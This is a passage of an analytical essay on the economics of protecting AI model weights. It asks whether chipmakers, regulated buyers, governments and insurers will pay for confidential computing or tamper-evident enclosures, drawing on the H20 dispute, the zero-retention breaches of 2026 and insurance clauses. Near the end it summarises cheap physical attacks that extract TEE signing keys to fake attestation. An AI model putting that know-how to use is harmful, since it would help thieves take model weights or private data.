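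These are a few opinions from 2024, and security specialists want more security than most customers will pay for. But the opinions fit Hastings's older argument that hardware stays insecure mainly because the companies able to fix it find ways to avoid the cost, not because engineers lack solutions.

One of his examples is Rowhammer, a flaw in computer memory that researchers revealed in 2014. Reading one row of memory repeatedly can change the data in neighboring rows. Users could reduce the danger by refreshing the memory more often, but this slowed their computers and used more energy. The makers of memory chips and the makers of memory controllers could each argue that the other should fix it. Both belonged to JEDEC, the industry's standards body, as did large buyers of memory, who stood to lose more from the flaw. JEDEC soon added an optional defense to one of its standards, but attackers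 could get around it by targeting many rows at once.

Responsibility for physically protecting AI chips is similarly divided. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes the confidential machines sold by Microsoft and Google as collaborations between chipmakers and clouds, because the chip provides the isolation and the cloud company guards the building. The chipmaker can therefore treat physical attack as the cloud company's problem, while the cloud company can say it doesn't design chips. A company that builds servers could make the same excuse. AI hardware has no agreed standard for tamper protection that would settle who does what.

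A chipmaker also takes a risk by promising physical security. It usually can't fix hardware flaws in chips it has already sold. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A chipmaker would be unlikely to replace them all, but advertising an enclosure as secure would invite researchers to break it and customers to complain when they did. It is safer to state that physical attacks are outside the product's threat model, as NVIDIA does.

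NVIDIA has nevertheless made some physical attacks harder by encrypting the links between its newer chips. The company appears willing to add physical protection when that protection comes with a feature it already wants to sell.

### The H20 dispute

Another reason for chipmakers to be cautious is that foreign buyers may mistake protection for a means of control. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator wanted an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" because it was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

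In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Neither point shows that the H20 contained such features, and NVIDIA denied that it did. But the company could still lose sales in China, where the Trump administration had lifted a restriction on selling the H20 only weeks earlier.

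Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would have required a way to verify the location of exported AI chips within 180 days, followed by a study of further measures that the government might make compulsory. According to CSIS, those measures could include anti-tamper features and throttling, which deliberately slows a chip down, so a foreign buyer who read the bill would have seen tamper protection listed alongside a way to control the chips.

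NVIDIA responded publicly within days. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with a backdoor for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it undermined users' confidence.

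CSIS found that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel had neither endorsed nor openly opposed the bill. According to CSIS, their main worry, ahead of the engineering cost, was that foreign customers would come to see American chips as instruments of American regulation and buy from someone else. CSIS saw no clear commercial benefit to the companies from the extra work.

None of this rules out tamper-evident hardware that serves the machine's owner. Reber himself accepts smartphone features such as remote wipe, because "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". A seal inspected by a datacenter's own staff gives outsiders no power. A tamper-responsive enclosure can respond to drilling without accepting commands from anybody, and it can erase the keys while leaving the chip usable. Even the remote "kill switches" that OpenAI suggested in 2024 were meant to protect OpenAI's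 own models.

NVIDIA's later conduct is consistent with this distinction. In June 2026, less than a year after the dispute, NVIDIA was advertising that its technology helps establish that Apple's service runs on "genuine, untampered NVIDIA GPUs". The company is evidently comfortable with helping to show that its hardware is intact, as long as nobody else can use the same mechanism to turn the hardware off.

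The distinction is harder to draw when one company owns the weights and another owns the machine. If a developer's model runs in a customer's building, an enclosure that erases the developer's keys protects the developer, even though the customer paid for the equipment. The customer keeps a working chip but may lose the model it bought the chip to run. A foreign government would also have trouble confirming that a sealed box does only what its maker claims, particularly if the United States might later require similar boxes to enforce its own rules.

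A chipmaker could reduce the suspicion by making the enclosure optional and opening its design to inspection, as Apple does with its server software. But it would still risk losing foreign sales over a product that mainly benefits the companies that own the weights. Unless those companies pay enough to cover that risk, the chipmaker is better off leaving the enclosure out.

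## Do regulated industries and government agencies pay for it?

Some hospitals, banks and government agencies pay for confidential computing, mainly to protect their own data. An AI developer benefits only if its weights are inside the same protected area as that data. Apart from armed forces and intelligence agencies, few of these buyers have much reason to pay for tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures.

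Suppose a hospital spends $1 million a year on cloud GPUs that summarize patient records with a closed model. A leak of the records would cost it $20 million, and each year there is a 1% chance that an intruder or someone at the cloud company steals them. If confidential computing cuts that chance to 0.2%, it saves the hospital $160,000 a year in expected losses, so the hospital should accept a 10% surcharge of $100,000. The value of the model's weights doesn't affect this decision, because the hospital loses nothing if someone steals them.

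An enclosure is harder to sell to this hospital. If half of the remaining risk comes from people who can open the server, stopping all of them is worth $20,000 a year, or 2% of the bill. That estimate is probably too high, because a technician who reads the server's memory gets only the records in use at that moment.

### When does the buyer's protection cover the weights?

*private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out that the TEE hiding the hospital's records can also hide the weights. BeeKeeperAI, a company that grew out of the University of California, San Francisco, built its business on running a developer's algorithm on a hospital's records inside a TEE, so that neither party sees the other's records or algorithm. The weights are safe only if the developer also controls the key that decrypts them.

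Many buyers of AI for sensitive data don't need to protect a developer's weights. A hospital with its own datacenter may trust its staff and leave confidential mode off, because the main effect it would notice is slower performance. If the hospital runs an open-weight model, it has no secret weights to protect.

Government rules can push agencies toward the same choice. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes guidelines from Taiwan's Executive Yuan that forbid its staff to give generative AI confidential or personal information. The guidelines allow exceptions for closed, on-premises deployments, depending on how the information is classified, once the agency has confirmed that the environment is secure. Hong Kong's July 2026 guide tells government staff not to put classified or personal data into external or public AI platforms. An agency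 could comply with either by running a free model on its own server, without a TEE.

### Does regulation require confidential computing?

The main rules on American health records, European finance and payment cards don't fully support NVIDIA's statement that "in many cases regulation requires the use of confidential computing".

| Rule | Encrypting data in use | Physical tampering |
|---|---|---|
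| HIPAA Security Rule (American health records) | Permits it, but mentions only stored and transmitted data | Asks for plans to guard equipment against tampering, with no particular hardware |
| Technical standard under DORA (EU finance) | Encourages it "where necessary", and accepts alternatives | Asks for protection of premises and equipment, with no tamper-evident servers |
| PCI DSS (payment cards) | Permits it, but does not require encryption in working memory | Requires inspection of card readers, and physical access controls for servers |

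HIPAA's encryption provisions are "addressable", meaning a hospital must adopt them if they are reasonable in its circumstances, or else record why they aren't and use a suitable alternative. In January 2025 the US health department proposed making encryption compulsory for stored and transmitted records, but not for data in use. HIPAA's provision on tampering is also addressable, and a hospital can normally satisfy it with locks, guards and visitor logs.

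The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, comes closest to NVIDIA's description. Its technical standard requires each firm to write an encryption policy that covers data in use where necessary. A firm that cannot encrypt data in use must process it in a separated and protected environment or take equivalent measures. A TEE is an obvious way to comply, but a bank could argue that an isolated server in a locked room is enough.

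PCI DSS is a private standard that card companies enforce through contracts. Criminals can get at card readers in shops, so the standard requires shops to check them periodically for signs of tampering. Related standards require the readers to erase their keys when someone breaks in. A card reader resembles an AI server on a customer's premises, since both hold one company's secrets in another company's building. But the card companies wrote these rules to protect payment data, and they have no similar reason to protect an AI developer's weights.

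Some rules are stricter, such as the specification for Germany's electronic patient record. It requires operators to process records in an environment that their own staff can't see into. It also requires a technical barrier that blocks physical access to the hardware until nobody can extract patient data from it. This comes close to requiring tamper response, and it shows that a health regulator can ask for it. But operators can comply with ordinary servers by wiping them before a cabinet opens, so the rule doesn't necessarily create demand for a new kind of AI chip.

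American federal agencies follow a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For the most sensitive unclassified systems, the catalog calls for a tamper protection program. Agencies can use seals, tamper-evident packaging and inspections for this. This creates a market for tamper evidence, but mostly for the cheapest kind.

NVIDIA's claim makes more sense if the regulation works indirectly. In *What Is Confidential Computing?*, NVIDIA says that the EU's data protection law (GDPR), its AI Act and national "sovereign mandates" keep sensitive data on companies' own premises, so the model must come to the data. A TEE can't satisfy a rule about where data may go, because encrypting data doesn't change its location. But if a bank must keep its data in Germany and wants to use a closed model, the developer may insist on a TEE before sending the weights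 there, even though the regulator requires only that the data stay in Germany.

Buyers also satisfy many of these rules through contracts. HIPAA, for example, lets a hospital give records to an outside company that signs an agreement to protect them. DigitalOcean's *AI Data Privacy* says one of the cloud company's file services is not HIPAA-compliant because it keeps files until the customer deletes them. HIPAA does not ban storing files, so this is the vendor's policy for its own service, but a hospital that reads it may well conclude that it must choose a service that promises to delete files to comply.

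### How many organizations use it?

The best-known survey comes from the technology's supporters. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose members include NVIDIA, Intel, Microsoft and Google, commissioned it from IDC, a market research company, and published it in December 2025. IDC surveyed more than 600 IT leaders in 15 industries. Three-quarters said their organizations were adopting confidential computing, but only 18% had it in production, while 57% were piloting or testing it.

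About 84% of respondents named the difficulty of validating attestations as an obstacle, 77% a belief that the technology is a niche product, and 75% a lack of skills, all of which have little to do with price. 77% said DORA made them more likely to consider confidential computing, so a rule can evidently increase interest without making the technology compulsory. But considering a product does not mean buying it, and the survey covers all confidential computing, including databases that run on ordinary processors and contain no AI model.

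The older named deployments mostly protect data rather than model weights. The Royal Bank of Canada used Microsoft's confidential computing to combine its customers' purchase data with retailers' data, without either side seeing the other's. Germany's electronic prescription service processes prescriptions in TEEs on Intel processors. These deployments are good evidence that banks and health systems will pay to protect data in use. They provide almost no evidence about weights, because neither was built around a valuable AI model.

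Market forecasts should carry even less weight. In 2021 Everest Group, a research firm working for the same consortium, predicted that the market would grow from about $2 billion that year to as much as $54 billion in 2026. Its slower scenario, with growth of 40 to 45% a year, implies roughly $11 billion to $13 billion in 2026. MarketsandMarkets, which sells market reports, estimated the market at $5.3 billion in 2023 and forecast $59.4 billion by 2028. These totals don't show how much buyers would pay to protect a developer's model.

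### The zero-retention failures of 2026

Most business customers who want privacy from an AI company have relied on a promise called zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that the company does not keep eligible customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing a request.

Privacy can evidently matter a great deal to customers even when it has no separate price. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep data from its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the decision to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success". Anthropic soon offered an alternative that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys.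 *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic does not charge for this and that customers pay only their cloud company's storage and traffic fees.

In November 2026 Dragos, an industrial security company, showed how weak such promises can be. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment with about two million prompts. Dragos sent them to widely used AI services between July and November, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). Each prompt contained unique web links and login credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. If anyone used a key, Dragos could tell which prompt the person had read.

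Attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies, and none knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tested some of the keys within hours. In the other two, the stolen requests included some marked for zero retention. In a marketplace where resellers compete on price to handle requests, sellers could turn on logging and keep customers' prompts without breaking into anything.

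Dragos also found that one Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts the lab received, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero retention. The Chinese developer MiniMax later explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and automatically visited some of them. It said it had found no sign of prompts or responses reaching third parties, apart from the link visits.

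A host that logs prompts after promising not to has broken its promise, but a host that stores nothing may keep its promise and still have an intruder copy prompts as they arrive. As Moore put it, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". In principle a TEE helps with both problems, as long as the intruder stays outside the TEE.

### Do buyers now want proof?

OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to many hosts, had listed retention policies "as reflected in each provider's terms", repeating the hosts' own promises. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three hosts and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's connection to one model), some only as a precaution. OpenRouter now requires "appropriate assurances and validation" before restoring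 that status, and it is adapting Dragos's test to run continually. It is moving from promises to evidence, but that evidence comes from planted secrets and checks on network paths, and OpenRouter did not say that hosts must use TEEs.

Buyers had shown little interest in TEEs before the reports. OpenRouter's customers could choose TEE-based hosts, but Miller (2026) estimates in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that these hosts carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion daily tokens, or 125 billion. These customers are not a good sample of hospitals and banks, and many probably shop on price.

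The incidents did not make TEEs look like an easy remedy either. According to Miller, one of the three hosts that OpenRouter removed was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based service. Phala had been receiving 40 to 75 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter, and has received none since 11 November. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. In the same month, NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that an intruder could have watched requests on one of the company's servers, including requests in confidential mode. A cautious hospital might reasonably put finding a more careful supplier ahead of finding one that uses TEEs.

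Customers also have simpler options. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that Dragos advises choosing hosts individually, avoiding reseller marketplaces and planting fake credentials to detect theft. Customers can also deal directly with the company that runs the model, or run an open model themselves. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for self-hosting is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, at $6,950, though Dragos thinks that for most teams self-hosting makes sense only for the most sensitive work.

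The leading developers are nevertheless moving toward offering proof. On 25 November OpenAI announced that it was testing Private Inference, which processes business customers' prompts inside attested TEEs, with a small group of customers. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the company had introduced the wider program on 29 September, which suggests that it was not responding to Dragos. 凤凰网 reports that the product is in alpha and has no announced price. Lawsuits may be another motive, since a company that holds no readable copy of its customers' chats has much less to hand over. In the *New York Times* copyright case, cited in *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats.

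OpenAI's test matters more for protecting weights than the events at OpenRouter. Independent hosts mostly run open-weight models, so customers moving to hosts that use trusted execution environments (TEEs) would do little for closed developers. If OpenAI moves its own best models into TEEs to reassure banks, the weights will have to go inside too. The effect on demand for tamper-evident enclosures is probably close to zero, because the thefts that Dragos detected did not depend on anyone opening a server, and customers who want proof that their prompts are private have no new reason to worry about physical tampering.

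### Are defense and intelligence agencies a large enough market?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies already buy tamper-protected equipment. The US National Security Agency certifies encryption devices for classified communications, and many of these devices erase their keys if someone opens them. The Defense Department's anti-tamper program is meant to stop an enemy who captures a weapon, or a foreign customer who buys one, from learning how it works. In both cases the government expects to lose control of some of the equipment.

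A government agency expects to keep control of its classified datacenters. Agencies pay for reinforced rooms, alarms, guards and staff with security clearances, so an enclosure around each accelerator would mainly add protection against a cleared insider. That threat is serious, but the agency can also address it by having technicians work in pairs. The case for an enclosure is stronger on a ship, at a forward base or in a vehicle, where an enemy might capture a server with a model on it. There are far fewer of these servers than there are in datacenters, and many will run smaller models on smaller chips.

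Public contracts suggest that government agencies buy only a small share of AI accelerators. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The agreements were largely for models and engineering, but even if the full $800 million had been spent on accelerators, it would have equaled about 0.7% of NVIDIA's $115 billion in datacenter revenue for the year to January 2025.

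Amazon's plans are much larger. In November 2025 it said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for American government customers. If half of that went on accelerators over five years (an illustrative assumption), the government would account for $5 billion a year, or about 4% of the same NVIDIA revenue and a smaller share of its current sales. A chipmaker would not slow every chip by 2% for customers who make up so little of its market.

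A separate version for agencies is more plausible. $5 billion buys about 167,000 accelerators at $30,000 each. Spreading the $500 million cost of designing a new chip over one year's purchases would add $3,000 to each, or 10%. An enclosure for an existing chip would be far cheaper to develop. If development cost $100 million, the upper end of the cost range for the research program that Petrie and Aarne proposed, it would add $600 per chip, or 2%, before the cost of manufacturing the enclosures.

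The agencies could therefore afford an enclosure, if they wanted one for whole datacenters and not only for the few machines an enemy might capture. Their money would help commercial buyers only if the design could be sold commercially. An agency that pays for protection against foreign intelligence services may prefer to keep the design secret or restrict its export, and then a developer with models in twenty countries couldn't use it.

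## Would insurers reward it or require it?

Insurers are unlikely to create much demand for confidential computing or tamper-evident hardware, because cyber policies generally don't cover the biggest cost of weight theft. An insurer gains from a customer's security only if it reduces the claims the insurer pays.

An insurer can reward better protection by charging customers less if they have it. It can require a particular protection by refusing to insure anyone who lacks it, or by refusing a claim from a customer who lied about having it. It can also exclude a type of loss, which leaves the customer with as much reason to prevent that loss as an uninsured company has. The customer still has to buy the hardware, so the insurer contributes at most a lower premium.

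### What does a cyber policy pay for?

When an intruder copies a developer's model, cyber insurance typically pays for investigators, lawyers and public relations, but usually not for the developer's lost lead over rivals, which was the $2 billion loss in the earlier example.

*Policy wording and guidance* from Beazley, a London insurer, covers the cost of restoring data but not lost profits or market share related to that data, "including but not limited to trade secrets". It also covers business interruption, but copying a model doesn't stop it running, and the cover excludes "loss of market". Coalition (2026), which arranges cyber insurance, used similar terms in a policy for an English town council, excluding the market value of digital assets and any misappropriation of trade secrets. That policy does cover up to 180 days of profit lost through bad publicity, but only if the incident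 affected the policyholder's customers, which a theft of weights might not do.

A large developer can negotiate its terms, unlike a town council that pays £198 a year and gets standard ones. But an insurer would have good reason to refuse the terms the developer asks for, because it can't easily check the developer's estimate of its lead.

Other kinds of insurance have similar gaps. Bloomberg Law's *Untested in Battle* describes a standard American exclusion for damages from access to confidential information, including trade secrets. A few specialists do insure the value of trade secrets. The insurer CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026 (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). But intellectual property insurance has traditionally paid mostly for infringement lawsuits, which are of limited use against a thief in another country.

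The hardware owner may have better cover than the weight owner. Beazley's definition of a data breach includes the theft of another company's trade secrets from the policyholder. If a bank runs a developer's model and someone copies the weights from the bank's hardware, the bank's insurer might have to pay for the investigation and for the developer's claim against the bank, depending on the policy's other exclusions. That insurer would have a reason to prefer banks that keep the weights inside a TEE. A developer could encourage this by requiring its on-premises customers to insure its weights, if they can find an insurer that will cover them.

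### Theft by a foreign government

Cyber policies commonly exclude some state-backed attacks, but the exclusions vary widely. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace of insurers, now requires its members to include a clause on such attacks in standalone cyber policies. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) sorts these clauses into seven types.

The strictest type of exclusion clause removes cover for every state-backed cyberattack, whether or not there is a war. Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023) does this, and specifically lists copying information among the excluded acts. A developer whose policy has this clause would have no cover for attacks by the foreign intelligence agencies that RAND's SL4 and SL5 are meant to withstand.

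Most of the clauses are narrower. In Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), 20 of the 31 entries belong to a type that excludes attacks made as part of a war and peacetime attacks that seriously harm the country where the affected computers are. The list doesn't show how many policies use each clause. An interviewee in Insurance Journal's *Lloyd’s Cyber War Exclusions* (2023) said the purpose is to exclude "catastrophic events that insurance cannot possibly sustainably cover". For seven entries, the peacetime exclusion doesn't apply if the attack affects only the policyholder.

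Some war exclusions may not apply to stolen weights. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) and Coalition's policy both define a state operation as one that disrupts, denies, degrades, manipulates or destroys information. Neither definition mentions copying, so a developer could argue that a thief who copied the weights without altering the original had done none of these things.

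The narrower clauses could still exclude the most serious thefts. Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025) applies when an attack has a "major detrimental impact" on a state's security or defence. If a foreign agency stole a model that could help it break into military networks, the insurer could argue that the theft had that effect. But the insurer would have to prove that a state was responsible, which may be difficult when the only trace is a copied file.

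American insurers outside Lloyd's have often used older exclusions written for conventional war. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that one of these exclusions didn't let insurers refuse to pay the drug company Merck for damage from NotPetya, malware that the US government had blamed on Russia. An American developer might therefore be covered for state-backed theft, but most policies would cover the cost of responding to the theft, not the value of the weights.

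### How large could a discount be?

Suppose an insurer did agree to pay for stolen weights, up to a limit of $50 million. In the earlier example, protected hardware cut the annual chance of theft from 5% to 1%. The insurer's expected payout would fall from $2.5 million to $500,000 a year, so it could cut the premium by at most $2 million a year without losing money on the change. The hardware costs the developer $100 million a year, so the discount would cover at most 2% of that cost.

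The discount for an enclosure would be smaller still. If the remaining 1% chance came entirely from people who can touch the machines, an enclosure that stopped all of them would save the insurer $500,000 a year. If the policy covered only the response to a theft, at $10 million per theft, the insurer would save $100,000 a year.

Large developers can buy more than $50 million of cover, though perhaps not enough to change the result. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, but one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even if a $300 million policy covered stolen weights in full, the hardware would save the insurer only $12 million a year.

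A discount also adds less to the developer's incentive than it seems to. Without insurance, the hardware reduces the developer's expected losses by $80 million a year. With the $50 million policy, $2 million of that reduction goes to the insurer, and a full discount returns it to the developer. Without a discount, the insured developer has slightly less reason to buy the hardware than it would have without insurance.

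Insurance adds an incentive when the insurer understands the risk better than the developer does, or when the developer needs the policy for another reason. For example, a large customer might refuse to deal with an uninsured supplier. Losing that customer could cost the developer far more than $2 million, so requiring the hardware as a condition of cover could be more effective than offering a discount. But another insurer could drop the condition and take the business.

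### Multi-factor authentication after the ransomware losses

Insurers have changed security practice before. Their clearest success is multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

Ransomware attacks on companies increased during 2020 and 2021. Fitch Ratings calculated that claims and legal costs for standalone American cyber policies rose to 73% of premiums in 2020, from an average of 42% over the previous five years. Insurers responded by raising prices and tightening conditions. The broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance prices were 130% higher in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. Many insurers began to refuse companies that lacked multi-factor authentication for remote access and administrators' accounts.

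Some insurers enforced the requirement for multi-factor authentication in court. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had said on its application that it protected its servers with multi-factor authentication, but had used it only for its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation.

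The requirement spread quickly, but its effect on security is less clear. In 2023 Marsh McLennan compared customers' security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that used multi-factor authentication for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data were about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack than companies that didn't. Using it in only some of these places made little difference.

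Academic studies give limited evidence that insurers improve security. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2019) examined policies filed with American state regulators and found that premiums depended more on a company's size than on its security measures. Jamie MacColl, Jason Nurse and James Sullivan (2021), writing for the British think tank RUSI, concluded that insurance had done less for security than policymakers had hoped. Both studies mostly describe the market before insurers tightened their conditions, so they may understate what insurers can do now.

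A theoretical model by Nikhil Shetty, Galina Schwartz and colleagues (2010) gives a more lasting reason for doubt. It assumes that each company's risk depends partly on everyone else's security. When competing insurers couldn't observe their customers' precautions, the insurance market usually failed to form. When insurers could observe and enforce precautions perfectly, customers were better off, but in most cases the network became less secure than it would have been without insurance. Each insurer wrote contracts to suit its own customers and had no reason to consider how their precautions would benefit others.

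Multi-factor authentication was also an unusually easy case. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, 2% of them suffer a ransomware attack each year, and each claim costs $1 million. The insurer sees 200 claims a year, enough to learn which precautions help. A precaution that halves the risk saves the insurer $10,000 per customer a year. If it costs $5 per employee per month, a customer with 100 employees could buy it for $6,000 a year, so the insurer can reasonably insist on it.

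Theft of weights is a much harder case. Few companies have leading closed models, and no thefts are publicly known, so an insurer can't compare the losses of developers with and without protected hardware. The protection also costs far more than it would save the insurer. If many developers depend on the same chips, one newly discovered flaw could lead to several large claims at once.

### What do AI insurers ask about?

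Many general insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI. ISO, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, now offers three exclusions for generative AI (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Under the broadest, available since January 2026, general liability policies (which cover harm to other people) no longer cover injury or property damage arising from generative AI. By April, five large insurers, including Chubb and AIG, had filed to use ISO's exclusions or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 such exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year (Rosanes 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

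Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that the exclusions are also spreading to professional liability policies. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Specialist insurers are starting to fill the gap. AIUC, a start-up that combines insurance with a security and reliability standard for AI agents, has raised $40 million. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) gives jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), hallucinations and data leaks as examples of risks an underwriter could price. Armilla sells AI liability insurance backed by Lloyd's insurers, and Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018.

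These products mainly cover harm that an AI system causes while a company is using it. An insurer concerned with that harm will look at the model's behavior before the hardware it runs on. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents, which gives insurers another reason to look beyond ordinary security measures.

No insurer appears to have said publicly that it asks applicants about confidential computing or tamper-evident hardware, or charges less to companies that use them. Some may ask privately, because insurers often negotiate large policies individually.

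Confidential computing is more likely to earn a discount than a tamper-evident enclosure. It can prevent leaks of customers' data, which insurers already cover. Attestation could also help an insurer check that a policyholder has turned the protection on, instead of relying on an application form as Travelers did. An enclosure would prevent few of the claims that insurers now pay. If an insurer covered stolen weights, tamper evidence might increase its costs, because a broken seal could lead the developer to discover and claim for a theft it would otherwise have missed.

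### If developers had to pay for what thieves do

An insurer would have more at stake if courts or new laws made developers pay for harm that others do with stolen weights. Suppose half of all thefts led to claims large enough to exhaust a $500 million liability policy. Cutting the annual chance of theft from 5% to 1% would save the insurer $10 million a year on average. That is still a tenth of the hardware's cost. But with $500 million at risk, the insurer might inspect the developer's security before agreeing to any policy.

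The developer would first have to find insurance. Coalition's policy excludes bodily injury, and ISO's broadest AI exclusion could remove coverage for both injury and property damage from a general liability policy. If a foreign government stole the weights, a strict state-attack clause could also exclude the claim. The developer would probably need a policy written for this risk, and the insurer could then make protected hardware a condition of coverage.

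Nuclear power is a useful precedent because large claims are very rare there too. The pool that insures American nuclear plants against liability sends engineers to inspect them. But federal law requires the plants' operators to carry that insurance. No comparable law appears to make AI developers insure against the misuse of stolen weights, so a developer that disliked an insurer's conditions could go without the policy.

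## Can buyers tell strong protection from weak?

Buyers can check a lot about the software on a confidential server, but very little about whether someone has interfered with the machine. A weak tamper-responsive enclosure could look the same from outside as a strong one, so the maker of a strong one would struggle to charge more for it.

### Akerlof's used cars

The economist George Akerlof analyzed this problem in 1970, with used cars as his example. To apply his argument to enclosures, suppose a strong enclosure costs $3,000 to make and is worth $4,000 to a developer, while a weak one costs $300 and is worth $500.

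Akerlof assumes that quality varies, that sellers know which products are good, and that buyers can't tell before paying. Good and bad products must then sell at the same price, and a careful buyer offers no more than their average value. If developers value a strong enclosure at $4,000 and a weak one at $500, and half the enclosures on sale are strong, that is $2,250. Akerlof also assumes that sellers of good products won't accept the average price. A strong enclosure costs $3,000 to make, so sellers would lose $750 on each one and stop making them, even though developers would have paid $4,000 for one they knew was strong. Buyers realize that only weak enclosures remain and offer at most $500.

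With these figures, the average enclosure is worth more to buyers than a strong one costs to make only if more than 71% of those on sale are strong. If 80% were strong, buyers would pay up to $3,300, and a manufacturer would earn $300 on a strong enclosure but $3,000 on a weak one. Unlike the owner of a used car, who has to sell the car he has, a manufacturer can choose to build the weak version, so the share of strong ones would fall.

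The buyer of a bad car finds out within months, but a developer with a weak enclosure may never find out, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place. A manufacturer of weak enclosures could therefore keep a good reputation for years.

Schneier's *A Security Market for Lemons* (2007) applied Akerlof's argument to encrypted USB memory sticks. One of them, the Secustick, supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords, which made it a cheap analogue of a tamper-responsive enclosure. Reviewers found that it didn't erase itself and that its data weren't encrypted. Although he is a well-known cryptographer, Schneier admitted that he couldn't say which of the other brands was better. The World Economic Forum's *How used-cars sales explain the cybersecurity market* (2020) describes a report that reached the same conclusion about cybersecurity products in general.

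In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Grigg (2008) argues that sellers of security products, like buyers, don't know how well the products work. Both can check that a burglar alarm beeps, but neither can easily test whether it stops burglars, because real burglars look for gaps the tests missed. If neither side knows the quality, Grigg expects buyers to copy one another's "best practices", partly because buyers are unlikely to be fired for choosing what everyone else buys. If he is right, a tamper-evident enclosure would sell badly until it became standard practice and quite well afterwards, regardless of its strength.

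Both arguments fit the near-absence of enclosures for AI chips, but neither is needed to explain it. A developer that expects to save little from an enclosure won't buy one even if it can judge its quality perfectly. Confidential computing is a better test of both arguments because it is commercially available and researchers have attacked it.

### What $1,000 of equipment could do

In September and October 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM, a physical attack on TEEs, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published two more, WireTap and TEE.fail. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with an older type of memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, put the cost of the hardware for those two attacks at between $50 and $1,000. TEE.fail worked on current Intel and AMD servers, also for under $1,000.

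Someone with physical access to a server could cheaply defeat both its protection and the attestation meant to show buyers that the protection is working. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they obtained signing keys from Intel machines that still had the highest trust rating. The keys let them pass attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing while running the work with no protection. NVIDIA's GPU mode is exposed because it relies on the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) as its trust anchor, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

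A thief can therefore buy a genuine server, extract its signing key at home and use it to request the key that decrypts the weights, without reaching the developer's own servers. The developer can prevent this by accepting only specific chips it knows are in safe places, but then it is relying on the security of those places.

The attacks also showed how poorly people had understood the product's strength. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. A buyer who relied on that figure would have worried about intelligence agencies but not about a dishonest repairman. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, though a successful thief would have had no reason to disclose it.

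### "Out of scope"

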